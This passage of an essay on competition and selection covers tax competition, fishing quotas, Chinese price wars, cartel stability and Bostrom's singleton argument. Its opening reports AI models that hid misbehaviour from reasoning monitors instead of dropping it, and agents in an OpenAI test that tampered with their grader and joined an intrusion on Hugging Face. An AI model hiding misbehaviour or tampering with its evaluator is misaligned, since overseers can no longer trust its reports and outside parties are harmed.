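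Better inspection does more good than heavier punishment. By the same formula, halving the error rate to 5% would remove the upper limit on the penalty, so selection would favour real helpfulness however harsh the penalty was. Raising the disadvantage of pretending from 15% to 20% would have the same effect.

AI systems have already responded to imperfect judges in this way, though through training rather than selection over many generations. Lo and Zhao cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalized models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. In the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in the intrusion.

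Penalties also work only while people control which systems multiply. Suppose people lost that control and then treated all AI systems alike, and that fully helpful systems multiplied 5% less than unhelpful ones in each generation. After 50 generations, or 25 years if each took six months, the ratio of fully helpful systems to unhelpful ones would have fallen to about 8% of its original value.

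## Does competition between countries push them to give up their surplus?

A country can restrict harmful AI systems or give its workers long holidays, but only within its own borders. A rival that instead puts its resources into growth or weapons may eventually become strong enough to take territory or dictate terms. Restraint at home therefore doesn't stop selection between countries. In 2024, Denmark abolished a public holiday, Great Prayer Day, to help pay for higher defence spending after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

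The argument applies only to what a state could stop paying for without becoming weaker. Schools and vaccinations often make a country stronger, so even a government that cared only about power would have reason to fund them. Holidays are harder to justify on those grounds.

How fast selection works depends on what it takes to beat a rival. Suppose two countries start out equal, and the one that spends more on leisure grows by 1.5% a year while the other grows by 2%. After a century, the second economy is 63% larger. If conquering the first country required an economy three times as large, the second would need more than 220 years of faster growth. Power also depends on more than economic size. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul.

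He also suggests that technology now changes too quickly for the most competitive institutions to spread everywhere before others become more competitive. Countries can therefore keep practices that hold them back, such as regulating nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. This protection may be temporary, because if technology eventually stops improving, the most competitive institutions will have more time to spread.

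### The spread of farming

Assadi's main historical example is farming replacing foraging. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, and one person in five can fight. The farmers would have 200 fighters to the foragers' 20, so they would probably win even if each forager fought twice as well. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody could have chosen it for everyone.

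Skeletons provide some evidence that early farmers were less healthy. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to earlier foragers, the first farmers were nearly four centimetres shorter than expected, which suggests worse nutrition or more disease in childhood. The margin of error was wide, though, and other signs of ill health in bones are hard to interpret. Someone who survived an illness for years may have damaged bones, while someone who died of it quickly leaves a skeleton that looks healthy.

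In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi mentions that some people think ancient DNA supports his account of displacement. It largely does in Europe. The first farmers in most of the continent descended mainly from migrants from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and only partly from local foragers. But Anatolia's early farmers descended mostly from local foragers, so people there adopted farming without being replaced. Around the Baltic, where fish were plentiful, foragers persisted for thousands of years after farming reached central Europe.

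DNA shows whose descendants survived but not how farmers replaced foragers. Farmers could have killed foragers, infected them or had more children than they did. In each case, farming spread because of its effect on population numbers, whether or not it made anyone's life better, which is what Assadi's argument depends on. The spread of farming is weaker evidence for bare subsistence. Farmers could store grain and rulers could tax it, so farming societies had a surplus that supported courts, temples and cities foragers never had, though most of it went to people other than the farmers.

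### Falling corporate tax rates

Modern governments compete for companies more often than for land. A company can report its profits in whichever country taxes them least, and small countries have the most to gain from offering a low rate. Suppose a small country has local profits of 10 and taxes them at 25%, which brings in 2.5. If a cut to 5% attracts another 100 of profit from abroad, its revenue rises to 5.5. The countries that had taxed that 100 at 25% lose 25 in total.

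Corporate tax rates have fallen much as this example predicts. The average rate around the world was about 40% in 1980 and about 23% in the early 2020s. But in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), corporate tax revenue rose from a little over 2% of national income in the early 1980s to about 3% just before the pandemic. Governments had removed deductions, more businesses had incorporated, and profits had grown. Revenue might have risen further without competition, but these figures contradict the prediction that competition would strip governments of corporate tax revenue.

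More than 135 countries and territories agreed in 2021 to limit tax competition with a global minimum tax. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million, and aims to make them pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate. If a country taxes a group's profits at 5%, it can collect the other 10% itself. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can collect the difference, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group does business can.

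A tax haven now has a reason to collect the 15% itself, because the company pays it in any case and whatever the haven leaves goes to another government. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large windfalls. Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax.

An OECD study, *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it in 2024, the tax's first year. Thomas, reporting on the results for Reuters, put the extra revenue at €79 billion to €109 billion, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts, with little evidence of lost jobs or investment. But investment decisions take longer than a year, and companies near the threshold may not behave like the largest ones. The Cato Institute's *Global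 Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* points out that the OECD projected a gain of 6.5% to 8.1% in 2024, and argues that the costs are too high for so little revenue.

The OECD (2026) now expects revenue to rise by 3.2% to 5.4% a year, and profit shifting to fall by 23% to 45%. Even a 45% fall would leave more than half of profit shifting in place.

### How countries compete above the floor

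The floor has a large gap because, in January 2026, the countries negotiating the rules exempted groups with US headquarters from the taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders. The official reason, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), is that US law already taxes those companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The groups still owe a top-up tax in any country that charges one on profits earned there. The exemption was still in force in late 2026. Officials added it to the standard reporting form in September, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026), and Skadden (2026) notes that a review due by 2029 could change it.

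US law is more lenient because it mostly combines a company's foreign profits. If a company earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 30% and 100 in one that doesn't tax it, its average rate is 15%. The global rules would add 15 of tax in the second country, but a rule based on the average would add nothing.

*Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) found that 155 of 218 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and India, had adopted no part of the minimum tax by 2026. Countries were more likely to introduce their own top-up tax if the home countries of their main foreign investors were ready to collect the money instead. That makes the US exemption more damaging, because it removes some of the pressure on tax havens to join.

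They also found that the long decline in tax rates appears to have slowed since 2021, although the pandemic may be part of the reason. Countries have begun to compete through tax credits. Suppose a company earns 100, owes 15 in tax and receives a credit of 5 for spending on research. If the credit counted as a tax cut, the company's rate would be 10%, and it would owe another 5 to reach the 15% minimum. But under the rules, a credit that the government is willing to pay out in cash counts as income. The rate is then 15/105, or 14.3%, and the company owes only 0.75 more. After the credit, it pays a total of 10.75, which is legal even though it is less than 15% of its earnings.

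Ireland, Singapore, Bermuda and other places have introduced or redesigned tax credits to suit the rules. Poorer countries have usually attracted companies with tax holidays, which the minimum tax makes much less useful, and many can't afford to hand out cash instead. The rule may have limited competition between rich countries while taking away one of the few ways poor countries could compete.

### Workers, pollution and welfare states

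Countries could also compete by letting companies treat workers badly. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati (2013) studied 135 countries and found that when labour standards fell in some, they tended to fall in others. The link was stronger for enforcement than for laws, as one would expect if governments wanted to attract investors without openly repealing protections. But Layna Mosley and Saika Uno (2007) found that developing countries with more foreign investment tended to have better labour rights, while those that traded more had worse ones. So the pressure seems to come more from buyers who can easily switch suppliers than from companies that build their own factories abroad.

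The evidence for a race to the bottom is weaker for pollution. Air pollution from US factories fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 even though they produced more, and Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) attributed most of the fall to stricter regulation, not to dirty industries moving abroad. A large market with strict rules can even raise standards in other places. Carmakers that want to sell in California have to meet its strict emissions rules, and once they have designed a cleaner car, they may as well sell it elsewhere.

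Welfare states are the clearest evidence against the claim that competition pushes countries to give up their surplus. Denmark and Sweden have combined open trade with generous welfare for decades. Each country's exports are worth more than half of its annual output, and each spends about a quarter of its national income on pensions, benefits, health care and other social programmes. Public social spending in the OECD rose from about 15% of national income in 1980 to about 21% in recent years, while trade grew rapidly. Dani Rodrik (1998) found that more open economies tend to have larger governments, perhaps because people exposed to foreign shocks want more insurance.

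This is partly because these countries mostly tax what can't easily leave. Denmark and Sweden tax most purchases at 25% and tax wages heavily, but their corporate tax rates are only slightly above 20%. This works well as long as most income goes to workers. If AI shifted most income from wages to the owners of computing power, governments would have to raise far more tax from those owners. They can't easily move a finished data centre, but they can build the next one in another country.

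### What if states stop needing their citizens?

Competition between countries may also be one reason governments came to treat people well. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued that democracy came more from this pressure than from moral progress. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies.

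In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government. They argue that a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work and taxes has little incentive to represent them. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools and eventually gets back $15 billion in extra taxes from better-paid workers. If AI takes over the work, the same spending on schools might bring back $1 billion, while $10 billion spent on data centres brings back $15 billion. Education would then come out of the country's surplus instead of helping it compete, and a rival that cut education spending would grow faster.

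States that depend on oil revenue are already in a similar position, and their citizens' lives vary widely. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens generous benefits but very little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and puts much of the revenue into a public fund. It may therefore matter whether democracy comes before the new income, since citizens who already control their government can decide how to use it.

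*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical set of notes on the paper, argues that humans would still own the capital after they stopped earning wages. AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income the AI systems had of their own at more than 50%. The notes accept that wealth and power could become very concentrated, but question why the leaders of a few countries and companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. There are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and honest AI advisers could warn them if they were heading towards that outcome. The notes estimate that a scenario in which AI systems do what people intend but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't do what people intend.

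This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would remain in control, but it offers ordinary citizens little reassurance, because a few leaders might well agree not to ruin each other and still have no reason to share what they own. Competition could also be harder to stop than the notes first suggest. The notes' strongest case for the paper involves about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. In that scenario, people who refuse to hand decisions to slightly untrustworthy AI lose ground to people who do, and those who hand them over come to believe they were right.

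In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides toward disaster almost without resistance. He argues that the feedback loops in their account only make matters worse, whereas in the past people who felt threatened by a technology have organized, protested and changed its course. He expects serious social conflict before AI reaches its full abilities, because people will see it coming. He is probably right that the slide would not be smooth. But strikes work because employers need workers, and governments have often extended rights when they needed soldiers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the cause, resistance will be most effective while people's work is still valuable, so waiting to see how serious the problem becomes could leave people with less power to resist.

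### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Competition between states could also end because one of them wins. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could do this without attacking anyone. When economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI can do all work, including physical work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. In Forethought's simplest version, output after t years is

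Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the speed. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose a leader has 60% of world output and initially grows by 5% a year, while the other countries trade with one another as a single bloc and grow by 3.3%.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
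| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output after 20 years, which is impossible, so the result depends on how far growth can go before it reaches a physical limit. If the leader ran short of energy or materials in year 15, it would have three quarters of world output and the others could start to catch up. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

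A country that starts with less than half of world output can't win in this way if the others trade freely among themselves, because their combined economy is larger and grows faster. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought suggests that AI might raise the US share to around 70%, by analogy with Britain, whose share grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Assadi uses a larger estimate of Britain's rise, from about 1% to 15%, and imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. That seems too high, because a country that grew as much relative to the rest of the world as Britain did on his figures would end up with about 76%. He adds that several countries might speed up together, which would leave the balance between them about the same.

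No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips in particular depend on suppliers in many countries. A leader that stopped trading would therefore become poorer for a while, though Forethought thinks it might accept this if its economy was about to start doubling every year. Copying is a more serious obstacle. The leader has to discover new technology, while other countries can buy its products, take them apart or hire people who know how to make them. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to factories in, say, Germany, which would then make the new robots. Stopping all this would take a large, well-coordinated effort that would cost the leader's own companies a lot of money.

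A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected copying to become much harder once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. On this view, even a small country could win if it was months or years ahead and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But even if the research stayed secret, rivals could still try to copy a robot by taking it apart.

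Allies who planned to outgrow everyone else together would have another reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding agreement might prevent this, and a single country could rely on its government to hold it together. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world if it made a determined effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks the most likely route is for a group of US allies to extend today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

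Space might offer another route to dominance, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was already dominant could lock in its position by claiming resources there. But a country with 60% of world output could become dominant this way only if a moderate lead was enough to win nearly all of the solar system's resources, such as 90%.

A country that had outgrown all the others would no longer have to give anything up to stay ahead, and could spend as much as it liked on leisure or art. The others wouldn't necessarily be poor. In the example, their output nearly triples in 20 years while their share of the total falls to 2%. But they would depend on the leader's willingness to leave them alone.

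## Which rules have stopped ruinous competition, and at what cost?

The global minimum tax limits competition between countries without ending it. Governments, companies and villages have tried similar limits in fishing, manufacturing and many skilled trades. Some have saved money that competitors were spending only to get ahead of one another, while others have mainly raised prices for the benefit of people already in the business.

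### Catch quotas and the race to fish

The simplest way to stop overfishing is to cap the total catch and close the season when boats reach the cap. This may save the fish, but it doesn't save the fishermen's profits. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith point out in *Slowing the race to fish* that it can even make boats race harder to fish, because each one tries to catch as much as it can before the season closes.

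In the earlier example of open access, 100 boats could catch 500 tonnes of fish in a full season, at a cost equal to the value of 250 tonnes. Suppose the government caps the catch at 500 tonnes but lets anyone fish. Suppose also that a boat costs the same to keep however short the season is. Boats then join until there are 200, which cuts the season to about half its length. Each boat catches 2.5 tonnes, just enough to cover its costs, so no profit is left.

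Individual quotas remove the reason to hurry. Each owner has a right to a share of the total catch and can take it at any time in the season, so a faster boat gains nothing by getting there first. In most schemes, owners can also sell or lease their shares. If the 200 boats each receive 2.5 tonnes of quota, they still make no money at first. But two owners can put both quotas on one boat, which catches 5 tonnes at a cost worth 2.5 tonnes. If everyone does this, 100 boats stay in port and the fishery earns a profit worth 250 tonnes a year. The quota owners keep that profit, and the crews of 100 boats lose their jobs.

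Alaska's halibut fishery had one of the worst races to catch fish. In the early 1990s, boats took most of the year's catch in openings of a day or two, whatever the weather. After individual quotas began in 1995, the season lasted about eight months.

To find out how typical this was, Birkenbach and her co-authors compared 39 US fisheries that had adopted quotas with similar ones that had not. They report in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* that boats with quotas took about a month longer on average to land 80% of the catch. A longer season is safer, and it lets fishermen sell more of their fish fresh instead of flooding the market. A few seasons became shorter, mostly for cheaper species in places where boats catch several kinds of fish. Fishermen there may have caught the cheaper fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones.

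Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, asked whether quotas also protect the fish. They collected records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had tradable quotas by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10% of its earlier peak. About 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and the rate among those with quotas was about half the rate among the others.

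Costello and colleagues matched quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or with similar species, in case governments had introduced quotas mainly where fish were already doing well. The estimated benefit hardly changed. Without quotas, the share of collapsed fisheries rose by about half a percentage point a year, and each year under quotas offset roughly that much. The researchers estimate that only 9% of fisheries would have collapsed by 2003 if all of them had switched to quotas in 1970.

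That is a broad conclusion to draw from about 1% of the world's fisheries. Tradable quotas also come with a scientific limit on the total catch and closer monitoring, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dividing up the catch from the effect of enforcing the limit. Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in a follow-up paper, *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, that later studies both support and challenge the result. *Fair Shares*, a critical report from the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems, cites evidence that quotas reduced the discarding of unwanted fish by 31% within five years but hardly changed the size of fish populations. There is therefore a stronger case that quotas slow the race to fish than that they rebuild stocks.

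### Who gained from the quotas?

After quotas began in the Bering Sea crab fishery in 2005, its two main fleets quickly shrank to less than a third of their earlier size. Abbott and colleagues (2010) found in *Employment and Remuneration Effects of IFQs* that crew numbers fell in proportion, although total hours crews spent fishing stayed about the same. Many who kept their jobs earned more per day and per season, but less for each unit of crab they landed.

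*Distributional Outcomes and Governance in Marine Fisheries* (Grainger, Nøstbakken and colleagues, 2025) reviews a later study that used detailed records of each boat. The study found that quotas had shifted income from captains, crews and boat owners to people who leased out their quota, though crew pay had also become steadier and more equal. One Alaskan fisherman told Hakai Magazine (*Choosing Winners and Losers in Alaska's Crab Fishery*) that lease payments can take more than half of a year's profits.

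Governments have usually given quotas away based on past catches, so the first owners receive the value of all future profits. In the example, 500 tonnes of quota bring in a profit worth 250 tonnes of fish a year, so each tonne of quota earns the value of half a tonne of fish a year. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent right to catch one tonne a year would sell for the price of 10 tonnes of fish. The fishery would still produce a surplus, but a newcomer who borrowed that sum would pay his whole profit to the bank as interest and earn only what he could have earned elsewhere.

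Rules that protect small owners have a cost too. When Norway allowed transfers of coastal cod quotas, smaller and older boats left in the greatest numbers. The Faroe Islands restricted permanent sales, which limited this kind of concentration but also held down the fishery's profits. In a model of Kodiak, Alaska, cited by Grainger and colleagues, quotas raised overall efficiency but reduced local jobs and population, because more of the income went to owners who lived elsewhere.

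### The fishers of Alanya

People can sometimes limit competition without government monitoring. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics for her research on shared resources, described one case in *Governing the Commons* (1990). About 100 fishers worked from small boats off Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. By the early 1970s, competition for the best fishing spots had become expensive and sometimes violent, and members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade trying solutions.

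They settled on a rota. Each September, they listed the licensed fishers and named every usable site, with the sites spaced so that one net wouldn't block the next. The fishers drew lots for their starting sites. Each fisher then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day from then until May, so that everyone had an equal chance at the migrating fish.

The rota took little effort to enforce. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site would arrive early and notice if somebody had taken it. The others would support him because they wanted the same protection on their own turn. The rota ended most of the fighting, though it didn't limit the total catch.

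Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and found that the lasting ones tended to share these conditions:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
- Most of the people who must follow the rules can help to change them.
- Those who check for cheating are users themselves or answer to the users.
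- Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
- Users have a cheap, local way to settle disputes.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- Large systems have several layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

Alanya met only some of these conditions. Ostrom considered its arrangement fragile, partly because it set no firm limit on the number of licensed fishers who could take part. With enough new licences, each fisher's turn at a good site would become too rare to be worth defending.

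Communities can also hold catch quotas. In the 1990s, the US government began to reserve about 10% of the Bering Sea catch for six non-profit organizations that represent 65 small, mostly Indigenous communities. The organizations can't sell these rights, which prevents one generation from taking the money that the next would have earned from them. But they can lease the rights to the industrial fleet and spend the money on harbours, boat loans and scholarships. *Long-term effects of group rights to fisheries* (Berman, 2024) used census records to compare these communities with neighbours that didn't qualify, and found that earnings and incomes had improved more in those that took part. To make the programme possible, the industrial fleet gave up about a tenth of the catch.

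### China's campaign against involution

Since 2024, China's government has been trying to stop price wars in much larger industries. It calls them "involution" (*neijuan*), meaning competition that exhausts firms without improving what they sell. In Trivium China's *Does China's Anti-involution Campaign Finally Have Teeth?* (2026), the analyst Cosimo Ries describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all the firms want the price war to stop, but any firm that stops cutting prices loses sales to the rest. The solar industry has lost money for about 14 quarters in a row, and profit margins in the car industry fell from nearly 8% in 2017 to about 1.5% in the first half of 2026.

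For most of that time, officials relied on meetings, warnings and promises of self-discipline. The law has changed more slowly. A revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, prohibits online platforms from making merchants sell below cost. In July 2025, the government also published a draft revision of the Price Law, the first since the law took effect in 1998. 聯合新聞網's *中國整治內捲式競爭 加速修訂價格法打擊低價傾銷* (2026) reports that officials were still working on it in September 2026.

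Selling below cost to drive out rivals was already illegal, but firms could hide it by leaving shipping or warranties out of their costs. Trivium China's *Beijing's Involution Toolkit* describes a newer approach that targets how carmakers fund price cuts. A common accounting standard makes below-cost sales easier to detect. Large carmakers have also promised to pay suppliers within 60 days, compared with an industry average of about 170. For a carmaker that buys 100 billion yuan of parts a year, paying after 60 days instead of 170 cuts the amount it owes suppliers at any time from about 47 billion yuan to about 16 billion, which removes what was in effect a free loan of about 30 billion.

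From April 2027, the government will also cut the tax rebate on exported electric cars from 13% to 9%. The lost 4% of the price is more than the industry's average margin, so many exporters will have to charge more. Foreign buyers would then pay for part of the industry's recovery. But Trivium China concludes that the campaign as a whole has not worked so far, and that the success of the new measures depends on enforcement.

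### Solar firms that can't stop producing

In the solar industry, the campaign has come close to creating a cartel. Eight companies control over 80% of China's effective capacity to make polysilicon, the purified material in most solar panels. In January 2026, the market regulator warned several of them not to coordinate capacity, sales or prices, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon leaders warned off coordination over monopoly concerns* (2026). All eight signed a "self-discipline" agreement in August and met again in October to discuss cutting output and ending below-cost sales, according to pv magazine's *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026).

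The price of polysilicon rose from 31 yuan a kilogram to about 40 by mid-September, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Prices in key segments of the PV industry chain rebounded in August* (2026). Yet monthly output grew for three straight months, to 120,400 tonnes in September, before falling to about 105,000 in October. Daqo New Energy (2026), one of the eight, produced 22% more in the third quarter than in the second.

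Daqo's accounts suggest why. It sold polysilicon for an average of $4.12 a kilogram, while its full production cost was $5.37. More than a dollar of that cost was the declining value of factories it had already built, and its cash cost was only $4.23. Once the price rose above $4.23, Daqo would lose less by producing more. An agreement that raises prices therefore gives every member a stronger reason to break it.

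Unsold stocks of polysilicon had reached a record 600,000 tonnes by August, enough to supply the world's wafer makers for more than six months. Hammer (2026) reports in *54 Prozent weniger Zubau* that China installed 54% less solar power in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and that four leading manufacturers still lost a combined 4.63 billion yuan in their latest results, despite improved margins. The higher polysilicon price has also hurt other solar firms by raising their costs while panel prices for large projects kept falling.

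The industry still has too many factories. In 2025, some of the leading firms were reportedly planning to buy and close a third of its polysilicon capacity, but Trivium China describes capacity cuts as the step the government keeps putting off. New energy-efficiency standards should force some older plants to close from 2027. Tongwei, the largest producer, says all its plants already comply, so the closures would mainly be at its competitors' plants.

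### The end of free lunches

Food delivery has recovered faster. Meituan and a company owned by Alibaba controlled about 90% of the market when the retailer JD.com entered in 2025, according to Inside Retail's *Inside China's food delivery price war and why regulators are intervening* (2026). All three paid for huge discounts, and some meals were free. 央视新闻's *外卖平台，不得如此"补贴"！* (2026) estimates that the price war cost them about 173 billion yuan in profit, as much as the whole industry had earned in its best five years.

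Customers got cheap meals, but restaurants paid for part of the discounts. One restaurant received 1.25 yuan for dumplings priced at 18 yuan. Researchers at Fudan University studied more than 40,000 restaurants and found that, after competition intensified in July 2025, orders rose by 7% while receipts fell by 4% and profits by 8.9%, according to 鉅亨網's *拒絕無效內卷！美團、京東、阿里外送業務巨虧百億 中國官方啟動反壟斷調查*.

Regulators summoned the companies several times, opened an inquiry in January 2026 and published ten draft rules in June. As 法治日報's *外卖平台补贴行为规范十条公开征求意见* (2026) explains, the draft would prohibit platforms from forcing restaurants to join or pay for discounts, and from using large, prolonged subsidies to shut out competition. Meituan made a profit of 2.07 billion yuan in the third quarter, compared with a loss of 18.6 billion yuan a year earlier.

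The draft rules can't explain much of the calmer market, because Meituan had already returned to profit in the second quarter. Analysts at the bank UBS, cited in etnet 經濟通's *美團* (2026), attribute the calm partly to pressure from regulators and partly to Alibaba and ByteDance moving money into AI. The companies had also lost so much money that they might have competed less aggressively anyway.

Customers now pay more. The average order is worth about 10% more than a year ago, though some of that increase comes from the disappearance of very cheap orders, not from higher prices for the same meal. Injury insurance, which became nationwide in July, has given riders some protection. 每经网's *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026) lists it among Meituan's higher costs. The draft rules could also make it harder for a new company to enter the market, since they call for platforms to fund subsidies from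 sources such as their own operating profits, and a newcomer has no such profits from delivery.

### When limits on entry mainly raise prices

Almost any business can describe its competition as ruinous. In the earlier monopoly example, holding the price at 14 instead of 8 gives the seller a profit of 360 but costs buyers 540. A catch quota is different because much of the spending it prevents benefits nobody. When a fisherman buys a bigger engine to beat other boats to the same fish, customers don't get any more fish.

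European craft guilds often limited how many people could enter a trade and whom members could train. In *The European Guilds* (2019), the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie concluded that guilds mostly served their members and the rulers who protected them, while keeping out women, Jews and migrants. Other historians, such as Stephan Epstein, have defended guilds for training apprentices. Guilds may have done both, but a guild could teach a craft without excluding everyone who had learned it elsewhere.

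Occupational licences are a modern version, and economists have measured their effects more precisely. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) compared US states that license the same occupations to different degrees. They estimated that licensing raises wages by about 15%, reduces employment in the occupation by 29%, and reduces the total benefit that workers and consumers get from it by about 12%.

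Workers bear about 70% of this loss and consumers about 30%. Consumers lose less because they value the work of licensed people more, which offsets most of the higher price. Higher wages make up for only about 60% of the cost of the training that a licence requires, so even people who get a licence don't gain on average. They use up its value in qualifying for it, much as rivals in a contest use up the value of the prize. People who already had a licence when the rules became stricter may do much better.

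New York City capped the number of cabs in 1937, and by 2014 a permit, known as a medallion, could sell for over $1 million. Like quota owners, medallion owners could lease their rights to people who did the work. Then Uber and similar companies put tens of thousands of other cars on the streets. Medallion prices collapsed, and drivers who had borrowed to buy medallions couldn't repay their loans.

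### What makes a limit last

A simple model of cheating helps to explain why some limits last longer than others. Suppose n equal firms agree to restrict competition and share a yearly profit. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit for k years, until the others notice and the agreement collapses, after which nobody earns any profit. With a discount factor of β, keeping to the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

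1/n ≥ 1 − βᵏ.

If β is 0.95, up to 20 firms can keep the agreement when the others notice cheating after one year, but only seven can when it takes three years. A firm close to bankruptcy has less reason to care about later years, which means a lower β. With a β of 0.8, the limit is five firms even if detection takes one year. The eight polysilicon companies could easily be too many, especially since other producers can expand when the eight cut back.

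Quick detection can make up for a large number of participants. If cheating lasted only a day, the formula would allow about 7,000 at a β of 0.95. Alanya's hundred fishers could see each other's boats every morning, but a solar company may not know what a rival produced until months later. In the largest fisheries, where the boats are far apart, regulators can put observers on board or weigh the catch in port.

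A large surplus also makes it easier to pay people to leave. Many of Iceland's first quota owners sold their shares for a windfall and left fishing, so they had less reason to oppose the quota system than the crews who lost jobs and had nothing to sell. Polysilicon makers, by contrast, must pay to close factories while losing money on the ones they keep.

But even a profitable and well-policed limit fails if outsiders can ignore it, as Uber did in New York. Most catch quotas apply within 200 nautical miles of a coast, where a single government can keep other boats out. Beyond that, countries have to rely on treaties, and a shipowner can avoid a treaty by registering the boat in a country that hasn't signed it.

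## Would a lasting limit on competition need a world authority?

A shipowner can escape a fishing treaty by registering the ship in a country that hasn't joined it, and any other limit on competition has the same gap if some country stays outside it. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could permanently protect ways of life that competition would otherwise remove. His argument applies only if competition, left alone, would favour agents that put everything into growth.

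### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Society could try to stop such pure competitors from appearing. Random copying errors would be easy to catch, since a computer can check each copy of a mind against the original before running it. But pure competitors could also arise as minds combined their parts in new ways, gained new abilities or learned from experience, and only a society that allowed almost no change could prevent that. Some people alive today would also choose to live this way, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. He would therefore use prevention only in clear cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

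The other option is to change which ways of life are profitable, by taxing joyless but efficient work and subsidizing agents who live for more than output. Bostrom prefers this to a ban, which would waste everything such work produces. Suppose that pure competitors earn 10% a year on their wealth and reinvest it all, while everyone else earns the same but spends 4% of their wealth each year on things they enjoy, so their wealth grows by 6%. If each group owns half of all wealth, a yearly tax of 2% on the pure competitors' wealth, paid to the others, makes both groups' wealth grow by 8%. If the others own only a tenth of all wealth, a tax of 0.4% is enough to equalize the growth rates.

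People who value enjoyment could in principle pay for it themselves, without a tax. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough, because of theft, races for unowned resources, drifting values and free riding. He suggests that people could partly guard against drifting values by giving someone they trust the power to undo changes to their minds that their earlier selves would have rejected. An emulation could appoint a copy of itself.

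A country that adopted the tax would also risk being outgrown by other countries. In the example it grows by 8% a year, while a country that starts at the same size but has only pure competitors grows by 10% and is more than six times as large after a century. Competition between countries would then bring selection back. The first country might even drop the tax long before anyone threatened it, because its leaders could foresee the threat. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it could accept slower growth forever.

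Bostrom also considers a fight over resources between the two kinds of agent. Those who enjoy life wouldn't necessarily die out, because alliances would probably mix both kinds. If technology let allies commit permanently, some of those who enjoy life could join the winning side and be safe from then on. But a permanent alliance with its own laws and no rivals would be a singleton, and the world would have reached it through a destructive war.

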